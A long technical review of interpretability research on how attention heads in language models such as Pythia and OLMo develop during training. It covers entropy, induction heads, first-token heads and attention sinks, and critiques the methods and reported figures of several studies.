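The two Qwen3 models, which have the same number of layers and heads, also had very similar entropies head by head. The researchers attribute this to the shared architecture, though related starting weights would be a more natural explanation. The architecture could make corresponding layers similar, but the heads within a layer start out largely interchangeable, so it wouldn't make head 7 in one model resemble head 7 in the other.

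### Do the same heads stay diffuse?

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether individual heads also settle early. They trained their 124M model for 5,000 updates and ranked its 144 heads by how much each head's attention pattern varied across texts. They selected the 36 heads that varied least, once at a quarter of training and again at the midpoint. In three runs with different seeds, 30 or 31 of the 36 heads in the first selection were also in the second.

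Two unrelated selections of 36 heads would share about nine, so the ranking was far from random. But some of the agreement probably reflects the heads' layers, because the selected heads were mostly in earlier layers and ranking by layer alone would also have produced overlapping selections.

Although the ranking measures variation between texts rather than entropy, the selected heads also had more diffuse attention. Their average normalised entropy was 0.837, compared with 0.678 for other heads from the same mix of layers. Over the model's full context of 4,096 tokens, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about 1,060 and 280 tokens. The selected heads also placed 19 per cent of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 per cent for the others.

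The quarter point came after 614 million tokens and the midpoint after 1.23 billion, equivalent to about steps 290 and 590 in Pythia. Measured in tokens, the ranking was therefore fairly stable well before Pythia's average had finished falling. The order of heads from most to least variable may settle while many of them are still sharpening. But comparing the quarter point with the midpoint doesn't show whether the same 36 heads would rank lowest in the finished model.

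Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the second half of training. At the midpoint, they replaced the attention of selected heads with patterns that depended only on token positions. They froze these patterns in one version and kept training them in another. With a quarter of the heads replaced, training the patterns gave a perplexity only 0.010 per cent lower than freezing them, so there was little left to improve in these heads' positional patterns.

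The result doesn't cover the other three-quarters of the heads, which include those that select tokens by content. Those heads may be less stable, as the turnover among the heads most important for grammatical number suggests.

### What changes the final level

The final level of concentration depends partly on the length of the sequences a model trains on. Muhtar and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same amount of computation for each length, and tested all of them on texts of 8,192 tokens. Averaged over three seeds, the share of attention weights below each of three thresholds (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001) rose with training sequence length.

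All the test texts had the same length, so text length can't explain the rise. A head that spread its attention uniformly over 8,192 tokens would give each one a weight of about 0.00012. About 98.5 per cent of a uniform head's visible weights would count as negligible with a threshold of 0.001, but none would with either of the lower thresholds, so the increase at those two is better evidence that attention had become more concentrated.

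Muhtar and colleagues suggest two causes: position encodings that favour some distances over others, and a softmax that becomes more peaked over longer sequences. The second needs qualification, because adding tokens with ordinary scores makes a softmax less peaked. But for one token to stand out in a longer sequence, its score must exceed the others by more. A token needs a score of about 5.5 to get half the weight against 255 tokens that score zero, and about 9.0 against 8,191. Training only on short sequences puts less pressure on a head to learn the larger gap, and a token with a score of 5.5 would get only 3 per cent of the weight in the longer sequence.

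The model trained on 256 tokens had never processed a text of 8,192 tokens, so its attention may be diffuse partly because its learned patterns fail at unfamiliar lengths. On texts of 256 tokens, its attention might be as concentrated as that of the other models.

More concentrated attention did not always go with better prediction. Perplexity fell from 18.51 for the model trained on sequences of 256 tokens to 14.51 at 2,048, barely changed at 4,096, and rose to 16.30 at 8,192. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive damping of the signal passing through the layers. Another possible cause is the smaller number of updates. To keep computation equal, they reduced the number of steps in proportion to sequence length, so the model trained on the longest sequences received 1/32 as many updates as the one trained on the shortest.

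The type of data also affects concentration. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences produced by simple algorithms before moving to other data. Some sequences consisted of correctly nested brackets, while others required the model to copy, reverse or sort a list. Their first experiments used small two-layer transformers, with ten seeds for each test. Initial training on brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent on a task that required retrieving one value from a list of 30 pairs.

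After this initial training, the small models had sharp attention patterns. Jiang and colleagues then kept only the sharpest heads when they moved to the new task. This worked as well as keeping all the heads, or better, so the benefit came from a subset of heads with low entropy.

The benefit depended on heads attending to the right tokens as well as to few of them. Jiang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty that encouraged sharper attention in general, and these models did not improve in the same way. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement, accuracy dropped dramatically.

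Jiang and colleagues found that procedural data also helped larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, when it made up as little as 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training tokens. But the evidence about sharp heads comes from the two-layer models, so it is unclear whether a full-sized language model would still have lower average entropy after billions of tokens of ordinary text.

### What an average hides

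A large change in one head can barely change the average over all heads. *Copying Before Suppression* traces a selected head in a 160M model back through its checkpoints. The head placed 0.047 of its attention on its target at step 512, 0.021 at step 1,000, 0.009 at step 2,000 and then 0.849 at step 3,000. If the model has 144 heads, like Pythia 160M, a jump of 0.84 in one of them raises the average by only 0.006.

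The same head also kept changing after Pythia 1.4B's average levelled off. Its attention to the target fell to 0.692 at step 5,000 and then rose to 0.934 by the end of training. In the 410M model, the selected head's attention to the target fell by more than half after step 3,000. If heads within one model moved in opposite directions, their changes could cancel out and leave the average flat. The average would also stay the same if a head switched from a previous-token pattern to an equally concentrated first-token one.

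A model's ability can change a lot while its average attention entropy barely changes. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B with the same pretraining, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length first. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the direct version scored 45.8 per cent and the reasoning version 71.7 per cent. Average entropy in the last four layers was 0.996 nats for the direct version and 1.006 for the reasoning version, an effective number of about 2.7 tokens in both cases.

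## In what order do heads take on their patterns, and do they keep them?

An average over all heads can show when attention becomes concentrated, but not which heads change first or whether they keep the patterns they learn. The oldest evidence on the order comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training. The loss, the model's average prediction error, has a visible bump during the same period but otherwise falls smoothly.

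Olsson and colleagues also measured how much a model benefits from having more earlier text. Their score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means a larger benefit. If those losses are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, for example, the score is −0.4. The benefit grew suddenly as the induction heads formed.

Later papers often call this a "phase transition", as if attention, loss and ability all changed in one event. Individual heads develop less uniformly. Two heads that look alike at the end of training may have formed thousands of steps apart, and some heads replace an early pattern with a different one.

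### Sixteen heads in a two-layer transformer

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer on part of the Pile and compared all its heads at many points up to step 50,000. The model had two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks.

Their main tool, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep the loss where it is. Consider all the settings near the current weights that raise the loss by less than a small amount *t*, and let V(*t*) be the volume they fill. The coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when *t* halves, in the limit of very small *t*:

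λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight and rises with the square of its distance from the best value. The range of acceptable settings is then proportional to √t, so halving *t* divides the range by √2, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance, the bottom of the curve is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A high λ therefore means the weights hold a lot of information that matters to the loss.

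The "refined" version applies this measure to one part of the model. Wang and colleagues hold all the weights outside a head fixed and vary only the weights inside it. They can also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to estimate how much of the head's information concerns that kind.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a model with many weights, so Wang and colleagues apply small random changes to the weights, while pulling them back towards the starting point, and estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss. The theory assumes that the starting point is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the ranking of heads more than the values. The coefficient also does not directly measure attention weights, so it can show when heads become different from one another but not when they become sparse.

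The curves for the 16 heads started close together and then separated. When Wang and colleagues used an automatic method to group the curves by shape, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. Two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token and two are induction heads. The other eleven help predict common sequences such as "Associated Press", or matching pairs such as opening and closing brackets. In the second layer, heads with low final coefficients tended to follow simple rules, while those with high coefficients had memorised more sequences.

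The table sets these changes against five stages that Hoogland and colleagues had identified in the same model.

| Stage | What the model learns | Changes in particular heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common pairs of tokens | One first-layer head begins to diverge from the others of its type |
| 2 | Longer common sequences | Towards the end, ablating the current-token head begins to do more damage |
| 3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500) | Attention to the previous token | First-layer heads begin to lose information about simple sequences |
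| 4 | Induction | The two induction heads form, and ablating the previous-token heads does more damage |
| 5 | Little that is new, as training converges | Second-layer heads specialise in more complex sequences |

The order fits the standard account of induction, in which an induction head uses information that a previous-token head has already moved. But the two induction heads formed at different times. On code, one head's coefficient peaked several thousand steps before the other's. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn and recalculated Olsson's score, and they again found that the two heads contributed at different times. The later head was more involved in repeated punctuation and other patterns common in code. A single drop in the whole model's score can therefore reflect several heads forming at different times.

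Several heads changed function during training. To find out what a head was doing at a given step, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. At step 8,500, the heads that would later serve as previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple common sequences. Their attention patterns did not necessarily change after that, because a head that attends to the previous token can help predict common three-token sequences well before an induction head uses its output.

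Other changes did involve attention. At step 8,500, one first-layer head spread its attention over all the earlier spaces in the text, but it had largely stopped doing so by the end of training. It had also predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but a second-layer head later took over that role. Another first-layer head initially handled fragments of words such as "transient" and ended up supporting the head that matches nested brackets.

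None of the 16 heads is labeled a first-token head, but the model may still have had some. The labels depend partly on which predictions get worse when a head is ablated, and ablating a head that does little besides attend to the first token would make few predictions worse. Comparing first-token heads with the other types requires looking for them directly.

### Three larger models

Xu does this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The preprint has a single author, covers one training run per model and relies on synthetic text. The test set contains 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each made up of random filler, a pair of random tokens A and B, more filler and a second A. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. The selectivity thresholds are again 50 for induction heads and 30 for first-token heads.

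The list of checkpoints contains errors. Xu claims ten checkpoints per model, but the main table has nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. Pythia's tenth checkpoint probably exists, because a separate table that follows one Pythia head has ten entries, whose token counts match steps 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 512, 3,000, 10,000, 38,000 and 143,000. The main table's figure of 8.4 million tokens for "step 8" would be correct for step 4, so a wrong label may explain one of the faulty conversions mentioned earlier. The text also refers to an OLMoE checkpoint at step 600,000 that is not in the main table.

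These slips do not affect the dates of the main changes, which come later in training. The following table gives the first sampled checkpoint at which each model passed a milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6.3 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 heads that favour the previous token | 6.3 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
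| At least 10% first-token heads | 6.3 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% first-token heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, so that entry means only "by 20 billion". In Pythia, three milestones share a date because the sample includes no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000.

Xu's comparison with random target positions narrows that gap. It also lists the highest true induction selectivity at five Pythia checkpoints, and at the first of these, step 1,000, it was already 125. If no head passed the threshold at step 512, as the analysis of turnover implies, the first induction head in Pythia 1B formed between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. That is well before the 6 billion in the table and slightly before Olsson's 2.5 billion, though the two studies define an induction head differently.

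However, some of the paper's dates disagree. In a table of when the final induction heads appear, one appears at 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia and one at 2 billion in OLMo. Elsewhere, Xu dates the first induction heads in these models to about 6 and 10 billion tokens, respectively. OLMo reaches the three-head milestone at 23 billion. These dates all fall early in training, but they are too inconsistent to give a more exact date for OLMo.

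### A change before the induction pattern

The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is head 4 of layer 4, counting both from 0. It changed in another way before it began to attend to induction targets. Xu recorded its output on all 2,000 sequences and calculated a participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the output varies.

| Tokens processed | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
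|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Between steps 64 and 256, the participation ratio rose tenfold and induction selectivity fell from 1.0, the value for even attention, to 0.2. By step 256, the head was giving the induction target only about a fifth of the weight it gave an average position.

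One plausible explanation is that the head had begun to concentrate on another token. A head that attends evenly to 256 random tokens outputs the average of their values, which is much the same for every sequence. If the head concentrates on one or two tokens, such as the current one, its output varies with those tokens. The ratio would then rise as attention sharpened, before the head began attending to its final target. Changes in the value vectors could also raise the ratio, and measuring attention entropy at steps 64 to 512 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

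Xu found that in all ten final induction heads sampled across the three models, the ratio rose before induction selectivity reached the threshold. The ratio also rises in other kinds of head, so it can show that a head is changing but not what the head will become.

### When and where first-token heads appear

First-token heads became much more numerous than any other type in the panel, but the increase had a different shape in each model.

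| Model | Share of heads classed as first-token heads |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0% at 1.1 billion tokens, 10.9% at 6.3 billion, 29.7% at 21 billion, 46.1% at 80 billion, 57.8% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 0% at 52 billion, 7.4% at 117 billion, 70.3% at 264 billion, 80.9% at 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 3.5% at 20 billion, 42.2% at 104 billion, 50.8% at 419 billion, 69.9% at 838 billion, 75.8% at 5,117 billion |

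The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens is the sum of Xu's counts for each layer. Xu describes the increase as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE and as a sharp phase transition in OLMo. OLMo's share rose by 63 percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints in the sample, but those checkpoints are 70,000 steps and 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire run. The rise was steeper than in the other two models, though it could still have been smooth.

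Xu also attributes the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, but according to AI2's model card, the two models were trained on different data. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is meant to show the effect of data, but OLMo also has a different design and twice as many heads per layer. The three curves show that the timing varies a lot between models, but they aren't enough to identify the cause.

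Xu's main claim is that induction heads form well before first-token heads. Xu compares the point in training when the third induction head appears with the point when half of all heads favour the first token. The second milestone takes 11.5 times as many tokens as the first in OLMo and 21 times as many in OLMoE. But three heads are only about 1 per cent of the 256 in either model, far fewer than half, so the second milestone would probably come later even if both types began to form together.

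A fairer test compares when each type reached three heads. In OLMo, induction heads did so first. The model had three of them at 23 billion tokens, while the table still shows no first-token heads at 52 billion. OLMoE can't show which type came first, because it already had at least five induction heads and nine first-token heads at its first public checkpoint. In Pythia, at least one induction head had formed by step 1,000, and the number of first-token heads rose from none at step 512 to 14 at step 3,000. Counts at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would settle the order in Pythia, and both checkpoints are public.

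Xu also wrongly says that Olsson and colleagues studied models of at most 100 million parameters. Their study included models of up to 13 billion parameters, although its causal evidence was strongest for small ones. Xu's new contribution is the direct comparison with first-token heads, rather than evidence at a larger scale.

In all three models, layers 0 and 1 had no first-token heads at any sampled checkpoint. As Xu notes, Xiao and colleagues had already seen a similar division in the finished Llama-2-7B, whose first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens. The evidence supports only the conclusion that heads in the first two layers of the three models did not learn to favour the first token. Xu calls this an architectural floor because it holds throughout training, but the architecture does not prevent a head in layer 0 from attending to the first token. The earliest checkpoints also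 add little evidence, since no layer had any first-token heads then.

In Pythia 1B, layers 2 and 3 had no qualifying heads either. The first 14 were scattered across layers 6 to 14, between the middle and the end of the model. Layer 4 still had none at step 3,000, but seven of its eight heads qualified at step 10,000 and all eight did at the end of training.

Xu concludes that first-token heads appear in the middle layers and spread outwards in all three models. This fits Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, which has 16 layers, however, all 19 first-token heads at 117 billion tokens were in layers 3 to 5, and by 264 billion they were in every layer from 2 to 15. Xu writes that the first one appeared even earlier, in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the paper's tables contradict this. More generally, first-token heads first appeared above the lowest layers that eventually had them.

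Layer 4 of Pythia 1B contains the strongest induction head, yet all eight heads in that layer have the first-token label at the end of training. The induction head must therefore prefer the first token even more strongly than its induction target. If Xu calculated selectivity by dividing by the measured attention to other positions, a score of 182 requires the head to place about 42 per cent of its attention on the induction target. The head would then be dividing most of its attention between that target and the first token.

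### Induction heads that lose their pattern

To find out whether heads keep a pattern, Xu screened all of them again at each checkpoint. The first heads to qualify as induction heads were mostly different from those that qualified at the end. Xu measures the overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The set sizes below are reconstructed from the reported overlaps, the sizes of the final sets and the heads that Xu lists as lost.

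| Model | Early induction heads | Final induction heads | In both sets | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

The overlaps are nearly equal, but the sets of heads changed in different ways. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three early heads and gained one or two. In OLMo, the single early head stayed and two more joined it. Even this account of OLMo is uncertain, because three heads passed the threshold at 23 billion tokens and one head in the final set did not qualify until the last checkpoint. At least one of those three must have dropped out, although Xu says that none did.

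With so few heads, one head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot. Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 and found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5. Some heads' selectivity changed too much for this to be a threshold effect. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Another OLMoE head rose from 25 to 165, and a Pythia head that did not qualify at first finished at 113.

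A head can stop attending to the induction target and still contribute to induction, so Xu also ablated the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, zeroing all three of these heads at the early checkpoint reduced accuracy on the synthetic test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become first-token heads, and zeroing them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, no larger an effect than ablating random heads in the same layers.

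In OLMoE, the effect of ablating a head that had lost its induction pattern depended on the pattern that replaced it. One such head came to favour the first token, and ablating it at the end of training lowered performance by only 0.3 points. The two strongest early induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after it. Ablating one of these lowered performance by 3.1 points. Ablating a head that had favoured duplicates from the start lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

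Xu infers that finding the earlier copy is a step in induction, and that these heads moved to a different role in the same mechanism. The ablations show that the model uses these heads in this test, but not how it uses them, and the standard account of induction relies on previous-token heads rather than duplicate-token heads. Patching the duplicate-token heads' output into only the induction heads would test the proposed connection.

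The finished models' accuracy of only 4 to 5 per cent on the synthetic test is a problem here too. Xu compared each ablation with four to eight random ones for this reason, but a small effect is still hard to distinguish from none. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points at the early checkpoint, so it must have been at least 10.2 per cent there, which means Pythia became worse at this test as training went on. In OLMoE, Xu confirmed that the final heads identified on synthetic text also carry out induction in natural text, but did not check this at earlier checkpoints.

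Other types of head were more stable. Under a stricter threshold, the number of first-token heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and none dropped out between samples. Heads that favour the previous token or their own position changed little in the two dense models. In OLMoE, 22 heads stopped favouring their own position and 29 started, so the total rose only from 37 to 44.

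A head that began to favour the first token continued to do so at later checkpoints, although these were widely spaced and could have missed brief departures. An induction head, by contrast, might not keep its pattern. This agrees with work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that a model can keep the same general method for a task while different heads carry it out.

### A head that sharpens late, and another that peaks and falls

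*Copying Before Suppression* traces individual heads back through training from the finished model, using natural-looking sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". In each finished model, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head that contributed most to choosing "Anna" over "Tom". From the final word, this head attends to the second "Tom" and lowers the model's score for that name.

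The table gives the head's attention to the second "Tom" and the direct effect of its output on the score for "Tom". A negative effect lowers the score.

| Step | 160M: attention | 160M: effect | 410M: attention | 410M: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
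| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 | – | – |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 | 0.336 | −2.105 |

In the 160M model, nearly all of the change in attention came between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The example sentence has 14 tokens if each word and the comma count as one, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the target, the second "Tom", about 0.071. At step 2,000 the head gave it only about an eighth of that. Its attention to the target had fallen before it rose, as also seems to have happened with the Pythia 1B induction head.

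Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the head's attention to its target fell by almost a fifth while its effect more than tripled. The head's output must have grown larger, or affected the name's score more directly, by enough to outweigh the loss of attention.

By the end of training, the 410M head gave its target less than half as much attention as it had at step 3,000. The measurements do not show where the lost attention went. It may have gone to the first token, as happened in some induction heads in Pythia 1B, in which case the head would still be sparse. It could also have spread over several tokens, which would have made the head more diffuse.

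For Pythia 1B there are only two measurements of attention to the target, 0.014 at step 1,000 and 0.527 at the end of training, so either kind of history is possible in between.

The researchers also tested whether the early head was just a weak version of the later one. In the 160M model at step 2,000, they multiplied the head's output by up to 16, and the model still chose the wrong name on most prompts. When they instead gave the early model the head's final weights, it chose the right name on 69 per cent of prompts. The head therefore had to learn a different computation rather than just strengthen its early one.

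Other heads had already begun to copy the repeated name. In a separate 160M run with checkpoints every 50 steps around this period, a group of copying heads had a measurable effect by step 1,800. A group of heads that lower the repeated name's score did not reliably help until step 6,000. Both step numbers depend on the size of the test set, because detecting a small effect takes more prompts.

*Copying Before Suppression* provides some support for this order from two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name was already affecting the answer, but replacing the output of the head that would later suppress the name changed almost nothing. By the end of training, the same replacement did substantial damage in both models. The suppressing head was head 10 of layer 10 in one run and head 7 of layer 10 in the other, so the paper gives better evidence for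 the order in which the two functions develop than for what happens to any particular head.

### More first-token heads, but no fall in average entropy

The number of first-token heads in Pythia 1B seems to conflict with the average entropy of Pythia 1.4B, which had almost reached its final level at about 6 billion tokens. At that point, only 14 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B were first-token heads, and another 60 became first-token heads over the rest of training. If each of those 60 had gone from diffuse attention to a strong focus on one token, average entropy should have kept falling.

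On a row of 256 tokens, even attention has an entropy of 5.55 nats. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.88 nats. If 60 of 128 heads changed from even attention to this pattern, the average entropy over all heads would fall by about 2.2 nats.

However, a head can count as a first-token head after a much smaller change. It needs to put only about 11 per cent of its weight on the first token, and if it spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is about 5.3 nats. If the 60 heads only just crossed this threshold, the average would fall by about 0.12 nats, which would be hard to see on a curve that had just dropped steeply. The number of first-token heads could then grow fourfold or more with almost no change in average entropy.

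The average could also have stayed flat because heads switched from one sharp pattern to another, or because opposite changes in different heads cancelled out. The three Pythia heads that went from induction to attending to the first token switched from one selective pattern to another, though Xu does not report their entropy.

The texts could also explain part of the difference. Xu's sequences consist mostly of unrelated random tokens, which give many heads nothing useful to attend to. The entropy curve comes from mathematical reasoning text with many repeated terms. During training, a head might learn to attend to the first token when there is no matching token, but still attend to matches when there are some. It would then become a first-token head on random text while its attention on mathematics stayed much the same. The two models also differ in size, depth and number of heads.

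Of these explanations, small threshold crossings and moves from one sharp pattern to another require the fewest coincidences, and both probably occurred. But the published figures don't show how many heads did each, because the entropy study reports only an average and Xu reports only labels.

The way to decide is to measure both quantities for every head in one model, on the same texts and at the same positions. With *w* as the weight on the first token and H′ as the entropy of the rescaled remainder, as in the earlier method for separating out sinks, the full entropy of the row is:

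H = −w ln w − (1 − w) ln(1 − w) + (1 − w)H′

The explanations predict different changes in these numbers after step 3,000. If heads are only just crossing the threshold, *w* should rise to around 0.1 while H′ stays high. If a head is switching from another token, *w* should rise as the weight on the old target falls, and H should change little. If opposite changes are cancelling, a histogram of H should widen while the average stays flat.

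The measurement should use both ordinary text and random sequences, to show how much of the disagreement comes from the test material. Pythia 1B would be the natural model to start with because its first-token counts already exist. The measurement should include training steps 1,000 and 2,000 to settle whether induction heads or first-token heads form first. Repeating it on Pythia 410M's ten training runs could then show whether the result holds across runs.

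## Why do so many heads end up attending to the first token?

First-token heads became the most common specialised type in the 1B models that Xu studied, and the softmax may be the reason. It makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no earlier token is useful, and attending to a token with a value vector near zero adds very little to the head's output.

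### A calculation with two tokens

Suppose a query can attend to two tokens, and one entry of the value vector is 0.1 for the first token and 1 for the second. With equal scores, each token gets a weight of 0.5, so the output for that entry is 0.55, which is noise if neither token is relevant.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering both scores equally doesn't shrink the output. Two scores of −5 give the same weights as two scores of 0. One score has to rise relative to the other. If the first token's score is 3 points higher, the weights become 0.953 and 0.047, and the output falls to 0.14, about a quarter of what it was.

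Gu and colleagues found that the first token has unusually small value vectors in several trained models, including Pythia 1B. Its keys are also small, which by itself would lower its attention scores, but the scores are high because the keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries from other positions.

The first token is a convenient target because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer depends only on its identity and position. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models add very large numbers, called massive activations, to a few entries of this vector.

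Each later layer rescales the first token's vector to a standard length before using it. If 4,095 entries have a size of 1 and one has a size of 1,000, rescaling reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. This removes most of the information about which word came first, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text and a head can learn queries that match it. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

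### Sinks in small models trained from scratch

Gu and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models to find out when attention sinks form. Each model had ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. They trained each one on 5 billion tokens from the Pile for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens, or about four passes over the data.

Under the default settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common afterwards. In tokens, that range is equivalent to about steps 500 to 1,000 of Pythia's training. By the end of training, 18.2 per cent of heads met the sink metric's threshold. The public models tested also had sinks, down to Pythia-14M, so the pattern doesn't require a large model.

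A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and left fewer of them, even when training lasted longer to compensate:

| Learning rate | Steps | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.2% | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.9% | 3.92 |
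| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

They conclude that sinks emerge once a model has trained effectively. That describes the course of a single run well, but the model with the lowest loss in the table has one of the smallest shares of sinks, so a model can evidently predict text well without many of them.

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, had a less regular effect:

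| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.4% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

The collapse at 2.0 and 5.0 came with a much higher loss, so these models had learned very little. Between 0.1 and 0.5, however, the share of sinks more than doubled while prediction got slightly worse.

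Based on 7-billion-parameter models, Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the share of heads with sinks as a good indicator of healthy training. But in one of their own comparisons, when they kept the learning rate high until the end instead of lowering it, the share rose from 46.0 to 56.8 per cent while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

The amount of distinct text also mattered. Gu and colleagues reduced the data while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and with only 50 or 100 million tokens the sink metric stayed below 1 per cent. They attribute this to the shortage of data itself and rule out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text. But these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks would normally appear, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

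Other changes to the data moved the sink. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink shifted to the second. When the same token always came second, 69 per cent of heads had a sink there and none had one on the first token. When that token always came first instead, 74 per cent of heads had a sink on it, about four times the default share. The number of first-token heads is therefore hard to compare between models trained with and without a fixed first token.

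Changing the loss function could move the sink too. When the model was trained to predict only the tokens after a five-token prefix, the sink could fall on any token in the prefix. When each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the sequence while that token was in the window, and did not move to the earliest token in the window after that. Small windows prevented sinks from forming.

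### Two tests of the explanation

If heads use the first token because its value is small, an artificial token with a value of zero should work just as well. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73 per cent of heads and disappeared from the first token, while the loss hardly changed. They then tried longer and longer vectors for the fixed value. At a length of 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent used the first token. This is good causal evidence that sinks tend to form where they contribute little to the output.

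The other test removed the requirement that weights sum to 1. It used a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. In the two-token example, scores of −5 would give each token a weight of 0.007, and the output would also be 0.007. A head can therefore switch off by lowering its scores.

With sigmoid attention, the sink metric fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent and the loss was slightly lower, at 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to 1, raised the metric to 30.2 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the metric from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. For unnormalised attention, the metric was calculated after rescaling the weights to sum to 1, so it measures the first token's share of whatever attention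 remained.

### A proof for one kind of task

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model needs a sink to solve one kind of task. Each sequence begins with a fixed opening token and has one trigger token at a random later position. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the opening one when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Each token carries a marker for its type, and all but the opening token also carry random content.

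If a position that should output zero gives substantial weight to an ordinary token, that token's value must be close to zero, or the output would be wrong. But a token has the same value whichever position attends to it, so the trigger position, whose average must include the token's content, would receive almost none of it. The model can avoid this conflict only by putting the weight on the opening token, which has no content.

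The theorem shows that if the worst-case error of a model with one attention layer is small enough, nearly all the weight at every non-trigger position goes to the first token, with probability as close to 1 as desired. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has such a sink at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo also constructs a one-layer model that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1.

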